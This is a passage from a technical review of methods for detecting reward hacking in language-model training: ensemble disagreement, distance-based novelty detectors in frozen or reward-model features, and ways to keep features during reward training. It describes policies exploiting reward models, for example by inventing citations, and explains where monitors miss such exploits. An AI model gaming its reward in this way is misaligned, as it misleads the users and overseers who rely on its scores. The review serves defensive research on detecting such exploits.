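σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the members' scores, is

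σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two always add up to σ². For errors of a given size, less disagreement means more error in the average. With J = 5 and σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The error that all members share cannot be recovered from the scores alone. If every member scores an exploit 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better. A developer needs an outside measurement of quality, such as a program that checks answers. Errors in that measurement also look like errors shared by all members, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two measurements with independent errors.

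Disagreement can also be high for harmless reasons. The preference loss lets each model add its own constant to all rewards for a prompt, and differences between those constants count as disagreement unless the developer removes them. To reduce these differences, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Building an ensemble from different base models should make its members' errors less alike. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. For questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama group gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma group to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when they trained models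 from both families on identical preferences. This result suggests that mixing families adds real variety, but also that the ensemble will disagree over values that have nothing to do with exploits.

Using models from different families has not been enough to prevent over-optimization so far. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average judgement of language models from four families first improved on GSM8K, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the average judgement kept rising. The experiment used general language models answering yes or no, not trained reward models, and it used their average, so their disagreement might still have given a warning.

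### Closer to the data, with more disagreement

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop study from June 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues found that distance and disagreement pointed in opposite directions. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs, each with a different value of β. Larger values keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then optimized each version against the average of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

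As β rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the responses moved slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, from a cosine distance of about 0.175 to 0.163 in one member's features. But disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09, and the study's measure of reward-hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 145.8. If this holds up, a distance detector would have ranked the most damaged policy as the safest, while disagreement would have ranked all three policies correctly.

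The evidence is only suggestive. With three conditions, any particular order arises by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation means little. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to less varied writing, but their measure of variety, the entropy of the policy's word choices, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in every condition. In their proof, entropy also rises with β, the opposite of what they set out to prove.

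The damage measure is doubtful too. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and adds up the periods when the first ratio exceeds the second. Most of the time the difference was negative because accuracy had grown proportionally more than the reward. In the low-β run it fell to about −3 million, probably because the first batch had no correct answers. The formula then divides by roughly 0.0000001, which turns a later accuracy of 36 percent into 3 million. Almost any later correct answer therefore makes the difference very negative, which the measure counts as no damage, so the low-β policy may look safe because of the division.

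The timing of the measurements also limits what we can conclude about detectors from the study. According to the published procedure, the researchers measured cosine distance before they optimized the policies against the reward models, so the distances describe the starting policies, not the exploits that emerged during optimization. The disagreement figures instead summarize the optimization.

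## Using a frozen pretrained encoder, alone or beside the reward model

If preference training removes the features that mark an exploit, a developer can instead measure distance using features from a pretrained encoder, a network trained on broad data such as web text and not on preference labels. The developer freezes the encoder's weights and uses it only to turn responses into feature vectors. The reward model still supplies the score, and the reference set stays the same. Preference training never changes the encoder, so it can't collapse these features.

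A very high reward guarantees a response some Mahalanobis distance in the features that enter the reward model's head, but switching to a frozen encoder loses that guarantee. The encoder may also represent the revealing feature too weakly for a distance to detect. The studies below tested frozen encoders on topics and image classes, not reward model exploits, so any conclusion about exploits is an inference.

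### Text from another source

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared the features of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, before and after it learned to classify text. The version tested has 768 features. The familiar texts were posts from 20 online newsgroups, and the novel ones came from seven other collections, including film reviews, picture captions and requests to a virtual assistant. With the threshold set to let through 95 percent of familiar posts, Mahalanobis distance in the frozen features let through almost none of the novel texts from six collections and 1.2 percent from the seventh. After ten passes of ordinary training on the newsgroup topics, it let through 9 to 29 percent, depending on the collection.

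Most of the damage came early. For one collection of sentence pairs, the share let through rose from zero to 22.1 percent after one pass and reached 28.5 percent after ten. One pass was about 2,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is comparable to a short reward-model run. Weight decay can't have removed anything in that time, since it shrinks a weight by only about 0.03 percent at these settings.

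The change in geometry suggests that detection suffers as much from novel texts crowding in among the training topics as from lost features. In the frozen features, the averages of the 20 topics lay 1.5 degrees apart, so the whole collection formed one tight cluster and other texts fell outside it. After one pass of training, the averages were about 90 degrees apart, and Uppaal and colleagues found that novel texts fell between the topic clusters. A reward model has no classes to push apart, so its features may spread less, or mainly along the direction of the reward.

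### Unseen classes from the same source

Frozen features did much worse when the familiar and novel texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a news site's categories into familiar and novel groups. With frozen features, nearest-neighbour distance missed 84.5 percent of the novel articles and Mahalanobis distance missed 93.9 percent, while guessing would miss 95 percent. Training the encoder on the familiar categories lowered both methods' miss rates to about 47 percent.

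Yang and colleagues found the same reversal with images. They held out a third of the classes in each collection and measured nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on the remaining classes. Averaged over every collection except the rock photographs, fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 0.9 to 25.4 percent for images from other domains but lowered it from 79.7 to 61.9 percent for the held-out classes. In the extreme case of butterflies, the frozen features ranked an unseen species as more novel than a familiar one only 53 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Mahalanobis distance in a different network trained on butterfly species. Training on a task discards some differences and sharpens others, and training on butterfly species sharpens the differences between species.

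Newer encoders have narrowed the gap. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) disputes the view that detecting close novelty requires fine-tuning. The paper used CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, and treated requests outside its listed purposes as novel. Mahalanobis distance with a single cloud had an AUROC of 0.791 in BERT, a model from 2018. In Qwen3, a recent family of language models, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the AUROC for one hard set of novel images rose from 0.700 in the smallest version to 0.908 in the largest.

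A detector with an AUROC of 0.903 still misses many novel requests at a strict threshold. If familiar and novel scores were both Gaussian with equal spread, it would catch about 31 percent of the novel requests at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Larger models also didn't always do better. On a second text benchmark, where the novel texts came from other collections, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951, below BERT's 0.965.

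### Which of these does an exploit resemble?

An exploit answers the same prompts as an ordinary response, in the same language, and comes from a further-trained version of the policy that produced the ordinary responses. Some exploits nevertheless amount to a change of domain. A policy that repeats one phrase for a page, or appends long unrelated passages, produces text unlike anything in the reference set. A frozen encoder should separate such text easily, but a person skimming a sample would notice it too.

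The answer with invented citations is harder to detect than an article from an unseen news category. The article differs in subject throughout, and language models represent subject well. An invented reference changes only a few names in an otherwise ordinary answer. The results for unseen classes are therefore the better guide to subtle exploits, but even they may be too optimistic.

Frozen features can still contain a good deal of information about a difference that distance mostly misses because variation in other directions outweighs it. Uppaal and colleagues further pretrained an encoder on the text of newsgroup posts, without the topic labels, then fitted only a linear classifier to its frozen features. The classifier identified the right topic 61 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing and 86 percent for full fine-tuning. Freezing an encoder protects against the loss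 of features, but it doesn't stop other variation from dominating the distance.

The 25-point gap in accuracy is also a reason to keep two networks. A developer could avoid collapse by training only the head of the reward model on frozen features, but the scores would probably be worse.

### Choosing the encoder

The base model from which reward training started is an obvious candidate for the encoder. It still has any features that training removed, and the developer has already run it when checking for lost features. If the reward model uses LoRA matrices, switching them off restores the base model without loading a second network.

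The starting policy may require even less extra compute. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already runs every response through a frozen copy of it to compare word probabilities, so using its hidden states adds almost no compute. The policy can serve as the encoder as long as its earlier training used example answers and no preference pairs.

Both candidates share their pretraining with the reward model or the policy, so they may also share its gaps. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles suggest that a model from a different pretraining run would have partly different gaps. Sentence-embedding models are riskier because their training typically rewards placing paraphrases close together, which can also discard differences in wording that might identify an exploit.

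An encoder's general quality is a poor basis for choosing it. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested many pretrained vision networks with ImageNet as the familiar set. Networks that differed by more than 10 points in classification accuracy often did not differ correspondingly in detection. With the same nearest-neighbour rule, the average FPR95 ranged from 30.1 percent for the best of twelve networks to 50.0 percent for the worst.

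Janiak and colleagues also tried to predict how well detection would work from familiar data alone. They multiplied the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions a point's nearest neighbours spread into, by a measure of how steeply the variance within each class falls from the largest direction to the smallest. A lower product correlated with better detection across networks and across versions of Mahalanobis distance. A developer could compute it for several encoders by treating types of prompt as classes. However, the correlation was found with photographs of unfamiliar objects and textures, and the calculation uses no information about exploits. Matched pairs that differ in a suspected exploit, such as true and false citations, are a more direct test of whether an encoder represents the difference.

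### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Barkley and colleagues took features from the second-to-last layer. Uppaal and colleagues found that moving one layer closer to the output made detection worse in their fine-tuned networks. On the sentence-pair dataset, the share let through rose from 28.5 to 37.3 percent. Neither study establishes which layer is best for detecting exploits. Training a probe at every layer can show where an encoder represents a given attribute, though a distance computed at that layer may still miss it.

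The token features then have to be reduced to one vector. In RoBERTa, where the first token's features draw on the whole text, they detected text from other sources about as well as the average over all tokens did. Both were nearly perfect, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. In models such as Qwen3, each token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first token's features therefore contain nothing about the response, which leaves the last token or an average.

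Averaging features over a whole answer dilutes an exploit that occupies a small part of it. If an invented reference takes up 20 of 400 tokens and shifts the features of each by one unit, the average moves by only 20/400 = 0.05 units. If the developer instead averages over windows of 40 tokens, the average for a window containing the whole reference moves by 0.5 units, ten times as much. Averages over shorter stretches are noisier, but if the tokens vary independently, the noise grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so the exploit stands out roughly three times as clearly.

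The detector would then use the largest distance among the windows. Long answers have more windows and so more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to come from the same maximum on familiar answers of similar length. In a related scheme, Barkley and colleagues scored the average from the start of a request up to each token. The earliest scores were unstable because they came from very few tokens, so scores from very short windows would probably be unstable too.

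### Including the prompt

The encoder needs to read the prompt as well as the response, because a response that answers the wrong question can look familiar on its own if it would be a normal reply to another prompt. But if the encoder's features are averaged over the prompt's tokens too, a long prompt dominates the average, and the detector flags an unusual question whatever the answer. A reasonable compromise is to feed in both and average over only the response's tokens.

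Even then, much of the variation between responses comes from their topics. A developer could remove most of it by comparing responses to the same prompt. For example, they could draw 16 responses from the starting policy and subtract their average features from those of the new response. Suppose the prompt accounts for 90 percent of the variance along some direction, and an exploit deviates by 3 standard deviations along it. After the subtraction, the standard deviation of ordinary responses falls to √(0.1 × 17/16) = 0.33 of its original value, where the factor 17/16 allows for error in the average of 16. The exploit's deviation is now 3/0.33, or about 9 standard deviations.

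The studies described here didn't test this suggestion. It would also prevent alarms caused only by a new topic, because the starting policy's answers shift along with the topic. Generating sixteen extra responses per prompt would take a lot of compute at every training step but would be practical for a fixed set of a few hundred monitoring prompts.

### Choosing the distance

The choice of detector made little difference in the larger encoders that Barkley and colleagues tested. They compared Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the familiar features and estimates how typical a new vector is of its surroundings. On the benchmark with texts from other collections, the smallest Qwen3 model gave an AUROC of 0.939 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.764 with ReSCOPED. The largest gave 0.951 and 0.949. The comparison covers only two methods, and the novel inputs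 differed from the familiar ones in subject or source.

Smaller encoders need more care. Uppaal and colleagues tested frozen RoBERTa features with long film reviews treated as familiar and sentences from other film reviews treated as novel. Mahalanobis distance missed 0.4 percent of the novel sentences, while nearest neighbours missed 21.0 percent. For the unseen news categories, nearest neighbours did somewhat better.

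Mahalanobis distance has the stronger case when an exploit shows up in a rarely used feature. Low-variance directions can matter in general-purpose encoders too. Janiak and colleagues removed directions one at a time and found that one vision transformer did best with mostly low-variance directions left. It had been pretrained on a broad image collection and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Other networks needed only a few high-variance directions. A developer who keeps only the high-variance directions to reduce noise could therefore discard the evidence of an exploit.

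Relative Mahalanobis distance is a refinement that subtracts the squared distance to the centre of all the familiar data from the squared distance to the nearest class average, each computed with its own covariance. Janiak and colleagues found that it improved detection most in networks without ImageNet fine-tuning, which are the closest counterparts to a frozen encoder. But it could hide the exploit if applied to responses with prompt types as the classes. Suppose the feature for invented citations has the same mean and spread for every prompt type and is uncorrelated with the other features. The invented citations in the earlier example then add 100 to both squared distances, and the subtraction cancels this increase, as it would for any feature that behaves the same way in all classes.

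A developer can also adjust the length of the feature vectors. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector z by ‖z‖^β, which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). A β of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and a β of 1 gives them all length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 50 and 80 shrink to lengths 7.1 and 8.9. The best β varied by network and dataset, and choosing it with the product described above usually worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1. For exploits, a developer should check on matched pairs that rescaling doesn't remove a difference that is mainly in vector length.

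### Alarms at harmless novelty

A general encoder represents many things unrelated to whether a score is right. If a policy learns to put comparisons into tables, its answers become novel in the encoder's features, even if the tables improve them. With more features, ordinary variation can also more easily swamp a deviation along one direction, so a larger encoder may represent an exploit more clearly and still make it harder to detect. With RoBERTa's 768 features, an otherwise typical response must deviate by almost 10 standard deviations along one direction for its expected squared Mahalanobis distance to reach the 1 percent threshold. With the 2,560 features of the largest Qwen3 model that Barkley and colleagues used, it must deviate by 13.

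Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue for using a system's own features instead. They wanted early warning that a robot was about to fail at a task such as stacking blocks. They argue that pure novelty detectors raise alarms in any new situation, including those the robot can handle. They therefore measure novelty in the features that the robot's control network computes from its camera images, where they say anomalies are more indicative of failure. The main experiments compared this detector with others that used the same network's features or its actions, but not with one that used a separate pretrained encoder, so the preference for the robot's own features is supported mostly by argument, not by experiments. The maths experiment by Yu and colleagues also supported using the reward model's features, but it compared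 them with those of a random network, not a pretrained one.

The argument is weaker for reward models. A feature that the reward model ignores can't change the score, but it can change the quality of the response, and an exploit is a gap between the two. If the reward model's features don't distinguish invented citations from real ones, an alarm that uses only those features can't flag a response for inventing citations. Covering differences missing from those features means accepting some false alarms.

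Requiring a second signal is another way to cut false alarms. Römer and colleagues also sampled several plans from the robot and measured how much the planned actions varied. With one fixed threshold per signal, raising an alarm only when both signals were high caught 59 percent of failures and flagged 13 percent of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either signal was high caught 93 percent of failures but flagged 57 percent of successful runs. They had set the thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent under familiar conditions. But many of the test runs used altered objects or positions, and the calibration sets contained only 10 or 50 runs, so these target rates predicted the actual rates poorly.

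For a reward model, a high reward is a better candidate for the second sign than distance in the model's own features, because every exploit has a high reward and feature collapse would suppress the distance signal. Ignoring novel responses with ordinary rewards would remove some alarms about harmless responses early in training, but few later, when nearly all of the policy's responses have high rewards.

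### A filter in one space and a detector in the other

Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of features without requiring agreement. A frozen network first decides whether an image belongs to the domain at all, and only images that pass go on to a detector in the trained network's features. Applied to responses, the procedure would be:

1. Collect a reference set of responses on which the reward model's accuracy is known, and compute their features in both the frozen encoder and the reward model.
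2. In the encoder's features, measure each reference response's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour and set the first threshold at the 99th percentile.
3. Flag a new response if its distance in the encoder's features exceeds that threshold.
4. If it passes, compute its distance in the reward model's features and flag it if that distance exceeds a second threshold.

Averaged over networks fine-tuned on each image collection except the rocks, nearest-neighbour distance alone had an FPR95 of 25.8 percent on images from other domains, and adding the DINOv2 filter reduced it to 2.5 percent. The filter also worked on neighbouring domains. In distinguishing chest X-rays from images of colon tissue, it cut the FPR95 of ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, from 41.0 to 0.4 percent. The gain was smaller with Mahalanobis distance as the second stage, where the average over the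 same collections fell from 16.2 to 11.8 percent.

The filter made almost no difference on unseen classes within the domain, where FPR95 with nearest neighbours went from 64.4 to 64.3 percent. This is expected, because those images belong to the domain and pass the first stage. If subtle exploits resemble unseen classes, the same design would catch large departures but leave the subtle ones to the reward model's features, where collapse may already have hidden them. The first stage helps with subtle exploits only if the encoder's distance is sensitive to them, so the choices of windows and prompts matter more here than they did for images.

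Yang and colleagues chose a filter over an average of the two scores because each detector is weak where the other is strong, so averaging would weaken both. Suppose each detector's score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar responses, the two scores are independent, and an exploit raises a detector's score by 3 when that detector's features reveal it. The table compares rules that each have a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

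| Rule | Exploit visible in one space | Exploit visible in both |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either score is high | 67% caught | 89% caught |
| Flag if the average is high | 42% caught | 97% caught |
| Flag only if both scores are high | 10% caught | 92% caught |

Averaging the reward model's and frozen encoder's novelty scores works best when the exploit is detectable in both feature spaces. Under feature collapse, it is detectable only in the frozen encoder's space, and flagging an input when either score is high works clearly better.

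### Splitting the alarm budget

When two detectors are used together, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the two are related. A developer who can accept false alarms on 1 percent of familiar responses can therefore allow each detector 0.5 percent by setting both thresholds at the 99.5th percentile. If the detectors are independent, the total is 1 − 0.995², or 0.9975 percent, just under the 1 percent limit. If they always flag the same responses, the total is only 0.5 percent, and the developer can lower both thresholds.

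Each detector loses some sensitivity when the budget is split. In the Gaussian example, a detector with the whole budget catches 75 percent of the exploits that its features reveal, and one with half the budget catches 66 percent. If matched pairs show that the reward model's features have lost most of the attributes of concern, the encoder should get more than half of the budget.

Raising the first-stage filter's threshold can make detection worse. Averaged over every image collection except the rocks, FPR95 on other domains was 2.2 percent with the filter at the 98th percentile, 2.5 at the 99th and 7.7 at the 99.9th. Yang and colleagues point out that the filter also sets a minimum on the share of familiar inputs flagged. At the 99th percentile, that minimum is about 1 percent, whatever the second-stage threshold.

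Thresholds this high require a lot of held-out data. Römer and colleagues set theirs by conformal prediction, which picks the threshold by rank among n calibration scores. It guarantees that a new familiar response exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 0.5 percent, provided that the new response and the calibration responses are interchangeable draws from the same source. This requires at least 199 calibration responses, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the largest score, which a single odd response can determine. With 1,000 responses, only about 5 lie beyond the true 99.5th percentile, give or take 2. With 10,000, about 50 do, give or take 7. Responses to the same prompt have correlated features, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts.

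The guarantee covers only familiar responses, so a policy whose style changes for good reasons will exceed the budget. It therefore helps to record which detector raised each alarm. If the encoder's distance is high and the reward model's is ordinary, a reviewer can compare the flagged response with its nearest neighbours in the reward model's features and look for a difference that those features don't capture.

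## Training the reward model to keep more features

The detector would not need a separate encoder if the reward model's own features kept the information it uses. A developer can preserve that information by constraining the network so that different inputs keep different features, adding a training task that depends on the information, or training the reward model to reproduce a frozen network's features. Most of the evidence on whether these methods improve novelty detection comes from image classifiers. The best evidence from reward models is about their accuracy rather than novelty detection.

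### Preserving distances between inputs

The most direct remedy is a constraint that forbids collapse. A network f meets the two-sided Lipschitz condition if every pair of inputs satisfies

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖,

with 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) describes two ways to impose this condition. A gradient penalty constrains how fast the output changes with the input, but it makes training take much more computation. Spectral normalization takes less computation and limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This alone gives only an upper bound on how fast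 the output changes. The lower bound depends on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Suppose a block computes x + g(x), and g changes by at most c times as much as its input, with c below 1. The block then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Over 32 blocks with c = 0.05, the total factor lies between 0.19 and 4.8. With c = 0.5, it lies between about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 430,000, which permits almost complete collapse.

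The best-known method of this kind is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output layer. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, and Liu and colleagues developed it further. The toy problem with two crescents required both parts. The Gaussian process alone couldn't solve it, and spectral normalization alone improved the features, but the ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the data.

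Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, compared SNGP with ordinary networks of three depths. They trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and used pictures of house numbers as novel inputs.

| Layers | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SNGP | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.927 | 0.976 |
| 101 | 95.8% | 91.9% | 0.922 | 0.906 |
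| 152 | 95.9% | 90.5% | 0.928 | 0.847 |

On this test, SNGP helped the shallowest network and harmed the other two. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it detected house numbers better at every depth but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.1 points. Benkert and colleagues attribute the decline with depth to the loosening bounds. Looser bounds could explain worse detection, but they don't obviously explain lower accuracy. Accuracy may fall because limiting every layer restricts what a deep network can learn.

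Zhang, Das and Kumar object to Lipschitz constraints for another reason. They cite a theorem that a function with a small upper Lipschitz constant has values concentrated around their mean, and they equate this concentration with collapse. But shrinking every feature by the same factor also lowers the constant, without changing Mahalanobis distance or the ranking of nearest-neighbour distances. Their method compares features with a set of learned prototypes. The proposition they offer to support it gives only an upper bound, which a network with constant output would also satisfy.

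### Which distance to preserve

Liu and colleagues noted that for text, the distance that matters is distance in meaning. But the inputs to a language model's first layer are vectors for individual tokens, so spectral normalization preserves differences in wording. Replacing a real author with another real one may change these vectors as much as replacing them with an invented one. The constraint keeps all three answers apart, but it doesn't put the invented citation any farther from familiar responses. To represent that a reference is false, the network has to use what it has learned about the literature, and preserving distances between tokens doesn't ensure that it will.

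Benkert and colleagues argue that preserving distances helps only when those distances carry information about the labels, and otherwise works against the training objective. In their tests on CIFAR-100, spectral normalization raised accuracy when they removed images at random but lowered it when they made many classes unbalanced. This is a problem for a novelty detector, because the features that would reveal an undiscovered exploit may carry no information about preference in the training data.

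Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to preferences. Their model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. They chose pairs because the arbitrary constant in a single reward makes its uncertainty hard to define. From the features h of the pair, the model computes

φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b are random and fixed, D is the number of random features, and s² sets their overall size. The uncertainty is

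u = √(1 + λ φ(h)ᵀ C φ(h)), with C⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, pᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i, and λ and τ are constants. The model divides its predicted difference by u, so a difference of 2 gives the first response an 88 percent chance of winning when u = 1 and a 62 percent chance when u = 4.

The formula resembles the earlier uncertainty estimate b√(hᵀM⁻¹h), with φ(h) in place of h. The earlier estimate is lowest when all the features are near zero, a weakness that using φ(h) removes. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is approximately s² exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), so a pair far from all the training pairs gets high uncertainty in any direction. But because u is a function of h, it can't recover a feature that h has lost.

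The uncertainty u was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the familiar data, and the model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger language model to judge also improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. So u helps flag pairs the model may misjudge, but these comparisons don't show that spectral normalization kept any features. Xu and colleagues applied the normalization only to the linear output layer in transformer blocks, so the lower bound doesn't cover the whole network.

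### Keeping the language-modelling head

A language model ends in a head that turns each token's features into probabilities for the next token. Developers normally replace it with the reward head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep both heads on the same hidden states. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) minimizes

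(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_reward is the usual preference loss and α sets the balance. They tried three text losses. The simplest was also the most reliable:

L_text = −log σ(β log π(x⁺)).

Here π(x⁺) is the probability that the language-modelling head gives to the preferred response, and β is a constant. For a response of ordinary length, this is almost the same as standard next-token training. If log π(x⁺) is −200 and β is 0.1, the gradient is β times the standard gradient, to within a few parts in a billion.

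The preference loss pushes the features only along w, while the text loss pushes them along the vectors for thousands of possible next tokens, so it supports many more directions. Some of these directions could matter for invented citations, because predicting the author's name after a paper's title requires information about who wrote the paper, and the same information could expose a false author. However, reward models usually read the reward at the last token, where there is little or nothing left to predict, so the text loss affects the features there mainly through the weights that all tokens share.

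Yang, Ding and colleagues derive the text loss by seeking a reward model that is robust to a policy trained to maximize its score. With a KL penalty, the best such policy has an exact formula, and under further assumptions the problem reduces to the preference loss plus text-generation losses. They then depart from the derivation by giving the reward and the text separate heads, so it motivates GRM but doesn't guarantee that GRM resists exploits.

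The table shows clear gains in accuracy, measured as the percentage of pairs that models with 2 billion parameters ranked correctly after training on 400,000 pairs. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are outside benchmarks.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
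| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 training pairs, GRM's lead over the standard model grew to 2.7 points on familiar data, 8.4 on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. Freezing everything below the head lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on familiar data in the larger experiment, so the features need to change during preference training. But keeping features that help to predict text didn't reduce accuracy. This suggests the conflict described by Benkert and colleagues depends on which distances a method preserves.

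GRM also resisted over-optimization. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, then used them to select the best of up to 405 responses. At 7 billion parameters, the responses selected by GRM reached an average gold reward of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. Under Proximal Policy Optimization, the gold reward fell early in training with the standard models but kept rising with GRM. The 7-billion-parameter reward models and the gold model came from the same base model, so they may share errors that this test can't reveal. But the smaller reward models, which came from a different base model, showed the same pattern.

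No one appears to have tested novelty detection in GRM's features. The closest evidence is the reward model for edited images described earlier, whose effective rank was higher when it also learned to write explanations. A higher effective rank doesn't ensure better detection, because the text loss also preserves topic, style and phrasing, and this ordinary variation could obscure an exploit. A probe might therefore recognize invented citations more accurately in GRM than in a standard reward model, while Mahalanobis distance detected them less well. A developer could test this by training two reward models on the same pairs, with α set to zero in one, and comparing how well the probe and Mahalanobis distance perform in each on matched pairs.

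### Learning from a frozen teacher

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes Teacher-Guided Training, in which a classifier, the student, learns to predict part of a frozen network's features. The teacher is DINOv2. Ordinary training already preserves the differences between classes, so the method removes them from the teacher's features and teaches the student what remains:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for the training images, their overall mean μ and the mean μ_c of each class.
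2. Put the differences μ_c − μ into the columns of a matrix U and form the projection P = U(UᵀU + εI)⁻¹Uᵀ, where ε is a small constant.
3. Compute the residual t(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ).
4. Add a small head g to the student and minimize the classification loss plus λ(1 − cos(g(z(x)), t(x))), where z(x) are the student's features.

For example, if the classes differ only along the first of three teacher features, an image whose features differ from the mean by (2, 1, −2) has a residual of (0, 1, −2). After training, the developer discards the teacher and the extra head, so the detector takes no more computation than before.

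The table gives average FPR95 in percent over eight image collections. ResNet-50 is a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Student and distance | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
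| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.3 | 21.5 | 68.3 | 64.2 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 31.9 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |

For ResNet-50 on other domains, the gain with Mahalanobis distance is 11.61 points. The reported gain with nearest neighbours is 12.87 points, although the averages in the paper's own table differ by 12.27. The effective rank also rose in 39 of 40 runs, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. The student was trained only on images from one domain, but learning the teacher's finer distinctions within that domain was enough to improve its detection of images from other domains.

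The DINOv2 results matter more for reward models because the student started from the same pretrained weights as the teacher, as would a reward model taught by its own base model. With Mahalanobis distance, the frozen teacher had an FPR95 of 1.1 percent on other domains. Fine-tuning raised this to 22.3 percent, and the teacher's guidance lowered it only to 21.5 percent. The paper suggests that the student had little to learn because its features were already close to the teacher's. This is hard to reconcile with the large loss of detection, since a student that still had the teacher's features would detect novelty about as well as the teacher. The extra head may partly explain why guidance helped so little. It can amplify faint features to match the teacher's, so the student can reach a low loss without keeping those features large enough to affect a distance.

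A reward model has no classes, but a developer could remove the direction that separates the average preferred response from the average rejected one. In a space with thousands of features, this would leave the teacher vector almost unchanged, so the method would be close to plain imitation of the base model.

The cosine loss also gives little weight to features that hardly vary. In the citations example, a determines the reward, so the projection removes it and leaves length (b) and invented citations (c). For a response with b = 1 and c = 0.1, one standard deviation each, ignoring c raises the loss by only 0.005. If the developer first scales each teacher feature to a standard deviation of 1, ignoring c raises the loss by 0.29. With thousands of features, ignoring any one of them raises the loss much less, and scaling would also amplify noise. The published experiments didn't use such scaling.

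### Reading earlier layers

An earlier layer may still contain a feature that the last layer has lost, and reading that earlier layer requires no retraining. Combining all layers greatly improved novelty detection with Mahalanobis distance in the original image experiments. In text classifiers, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found large differences between layers, and the last layer rarely performed best. The paper therefore computes a standard novelty score at every layer and combines the scores without using labelled novel examples.

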